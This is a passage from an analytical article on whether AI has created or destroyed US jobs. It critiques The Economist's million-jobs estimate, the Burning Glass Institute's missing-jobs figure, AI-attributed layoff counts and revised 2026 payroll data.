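In July, nearly 200 economists and other researchers, with Brynjolfsson among the organisers, warned that AI could displace workers on a large scale within a decade and urged policymakers to "act now", as Herrera reported. The Ramp and Revelio study covers firms that bought AI between 2022 and 2025, so it doesn't refute that warning, which concerns what much stronger systems might do later.

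In September, Gusto's finding that small AI users grew faster got similar treatment. Axios wrote that it ran "counter to the job apocalypse storyline".

### The Economist's million jobs

Early that month, The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* made a much bigger claim, estimating that AI had created about a million jobs in America, compared with roughly 200,000 layoffs attributed to AI since mid-2023. The article does not cite the Ramp and Revelio study, and its estimate measures something different because it includes jobs that come from building AI as well as from using it. An electrician who wires a data centre is counted even if her employer has never bought an AI product.

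The article gives several counts:

| Jobs counted | Number | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Five industries central to building data centres | 320,000 | Growth since 2023 beyond the wider trend in construction and manufacturing |
| Engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists | 730,000 | Growth since 2022 beyond that of all professional jobs |
| "AI jobs", estimated by Gad Levanon of the Burning Glass Institute | About 1 million | Career histories of people at AI-native firms or in AI roles elsewhere |
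| New AI-specific jobs, estimated by LinkedIn | 640,000 | LinkedIn's own analysis for 2023 to 2025 |
| New data-centre jobs, estimated by LinkedIn | Nearly 500,000 | LinkedIn's own estimate for 2023 to 2025 |

The Economist does not say which of these estimates it added. The first two come to 1.05 million, which fits the headline, but LinkedIn's two also come to about 1.1 million, and Levanon's alone is about a million. They can't all be added together because they include many of the same people. An AI engineer hired in 2024 could be in the 730,000, in Levanon's million and in LinkedIn's 640,000. Even the first two overlap, since an engineer at a transformer factory could be in one by industry and in the other by occupation. The agreement between Levanon's and LinkedIn's estimates is weaker support than it seems, because his career histories come mostly from LinkedIn.

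A more basic problem is that measuring growth above a trend attributes any unusually fast growth to AI. The Economist acknowledges that grid upgrades and other factory building explain some of the 320,000, and that AI did not create all of the 730,000.

The trend can also make AI appear to have created jobs when it has only destroyed them. Suppose a country has 5 million technical professionals and 5 million other professionals. The technical group grows 4% for reasons unrelated to AI, while AI eliminates 4% of the other jobs. Total professional employment stays the same, so the trend is flat and the technical group ends up 200,000 jobs above it. The method would count those 200,000 jobs as created by AI.

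The Economist also measured losses more narrowly than gains. The 200,000 figure covers layoffs attributed to AI, but not jobs that employers left empty or never created. The magazine suggested that the new jobs more than offset weaker back-office hiring, but it did not estimate how much weaker that hiring was. Since January 2023, employment has fallen about 10% among customer-service workers and about 15% among secretaries and administrative assistants. Official forecasters expect office and administrative jobs to fall by another 752,000 by 2035.

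Some occupations exposed to AI have grown, though. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of paralegals rose about 11% and the number of market-research analysts 6%, while total employment rose about 2.5%. These figures are better evidence for Slok's idea than the Ramp and Revelio study because they cover the kind of work he described, but they don't show that lower prices caused the growth.

In November, another report, by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, applied the trend method to job losses and got a larger number than The Economist's. Levanon is the institute's chief economist, and the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded RAISE US. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, white-collar employment was 31.9 million, 1.5 million below the level of about 33.4 million it would have reached if it had followed its path from 2005 to 2019. It had fallen by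 about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Their figure of 1.5 million is therefore no better an estimate of AI's effect than The Economist's figure of one million. The two figures are compatible, because technical professions can grow faster than others while total white-collar employment falls short of its old trend.

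The same report found that entry-level jobs made up a smaller share of advertisements in industries where AI use is widespread. In the year to June 2026, the share in those industries was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the wider economy barely changed.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

The Economist cites a count by the employment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas that American companies announced about 16,000 AI-related job cuts a month in 2026. That is about 1% of the 1.7 million workers employers shed in a typical month. But the pace has picked up. At that rate, companies would have announced about 128,000 cuts in the first eight months of 2026, well over half of the 200,000 announced since mid-2023, if the two figures are comparable.

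These counts depend on what companies choose to say, and some companies may blame AI for ordinary cost-cutting, a practice called "AI washing". Amazon cut about 30,000 jobs between late 2025 and early 2026 but told Herrera that AI was not the reason for most of its layoffs. Oracle tied thousands of layoffs to AI in a June filing, and outsiders can't easily check either company's account.

By July, companies had attributed nearly 102,000 job cuts in 2026 to AI, about a third of them in technology, according to PYMNTS. Christopher cites a tracker that had counted more than 160,000 layoffs at technology companies by about the same time. If the counts are comparable, companies blamed AI for only about a fifth of technology layoffs, but the tracker may include workers outside the United States.

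Christopher suggested that the Ramp and Revelio result points to AI washing, and Kharazian told him to be sceptical when chief executives attribute layoffs to AI. But growth at the small firms in the study can't show why Amazon or Oracle cut jobs.

Claims for unemployment insurance are a better check because they don't depend on a company's explanation. Herrera reports that the California Policy Lab found no statewide spike in claims from exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release, but did find more claims from college-educated workers in those occupations and from the San Francisco area. According to Christopher, people with master's degrees or doctorates in highly exposed jobs made about 13,000 claims in November 2022 and have made between 16,000 and 22,000 a month since mid-2023. Because that rise came so soon after ChatGPT's release, cuts following the pandemic hiring boom probably explain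 much of it.

### What the national figures can show

Herrera wrote just after a report that employers had unexpectedly cut 23,000 jobs in July, which he said "only added to the confusion". The Economist had a much stronger August report to cite. The official figures then changed as more employers sent in their data:

| Month in 2026 | First estimate of change in jobs | Estimate on 4 December |
|---|---|---|
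| July | −23,000 | −10,000 |
| August | +162,000 | +186,000 |
| September | +29,000 | +3,000 |
| October | +165,000 | +144,000 |
| November | −6,000 | −6,000 |

The first estimate of job growth in September was 29,000, the second was 60,000, and the latest is 3,000. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), a monthly change must reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant. Only the changes in August and October reach that threshold, and the falls in July and November are far below it. The figures in Money Tracker Daily add up to a gain of about 760,000 jobs over the 12 months to November, or 63,000 a month.

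That is slow growth, and other indicators are consistent with it. *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026) found that layoffs were very low and job advertisements on Indeed had stopped falling after almost four years. Berger described the trend in advertisements as "Recovery, maybe, but definitely not a boom."

Even perfectly accurate national job totals could not confirm or refute the Ramp and Revelio result. The estimated gain at firms that spent heavily on AI is about 4,500 jobs. If America had a hundred times as many such firms and AI caused all of their growth, they would have added 450,000 jobs over two years, or about 19,000 a month. That is less than a sixth of the smallest monthly change the official survey can reliably detect, and less than half the 42,000 jobs that health-care employers added in October.

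In the information sector, firms that spent heavily on AI had 13.4% more staff than comparable firms. Yet according to the official figures published in November, the sector as a whole lost about 33,000 jobs between August and October. Both can be true because the official figures cover every employer in the sector, including large technology companies and broadcasters, while the study compares AI adopters with each other. The two sets of figures also cover different periods.

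Payrolls also depend on how many people are available to work. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, which Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains by noting that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over the year. Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, called the report "awesomely strong" because so few people were left for employers to hire, but other analysts were alarmed.

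If AI had increased employers' demand for staff, a shrinking labour force could have kept the increase from showing in the payroll figures. A fall in demand could be just as hard to see in the unemployment rate, which leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

Comparing occupations removes some of these problems. According to SIEPR's brief, unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. That points to a generally weaker job market more than to damage from AI. The comparison could still miss a fall in hiring among young people, and it can't show whether the firms that bought AI grew or shrank.
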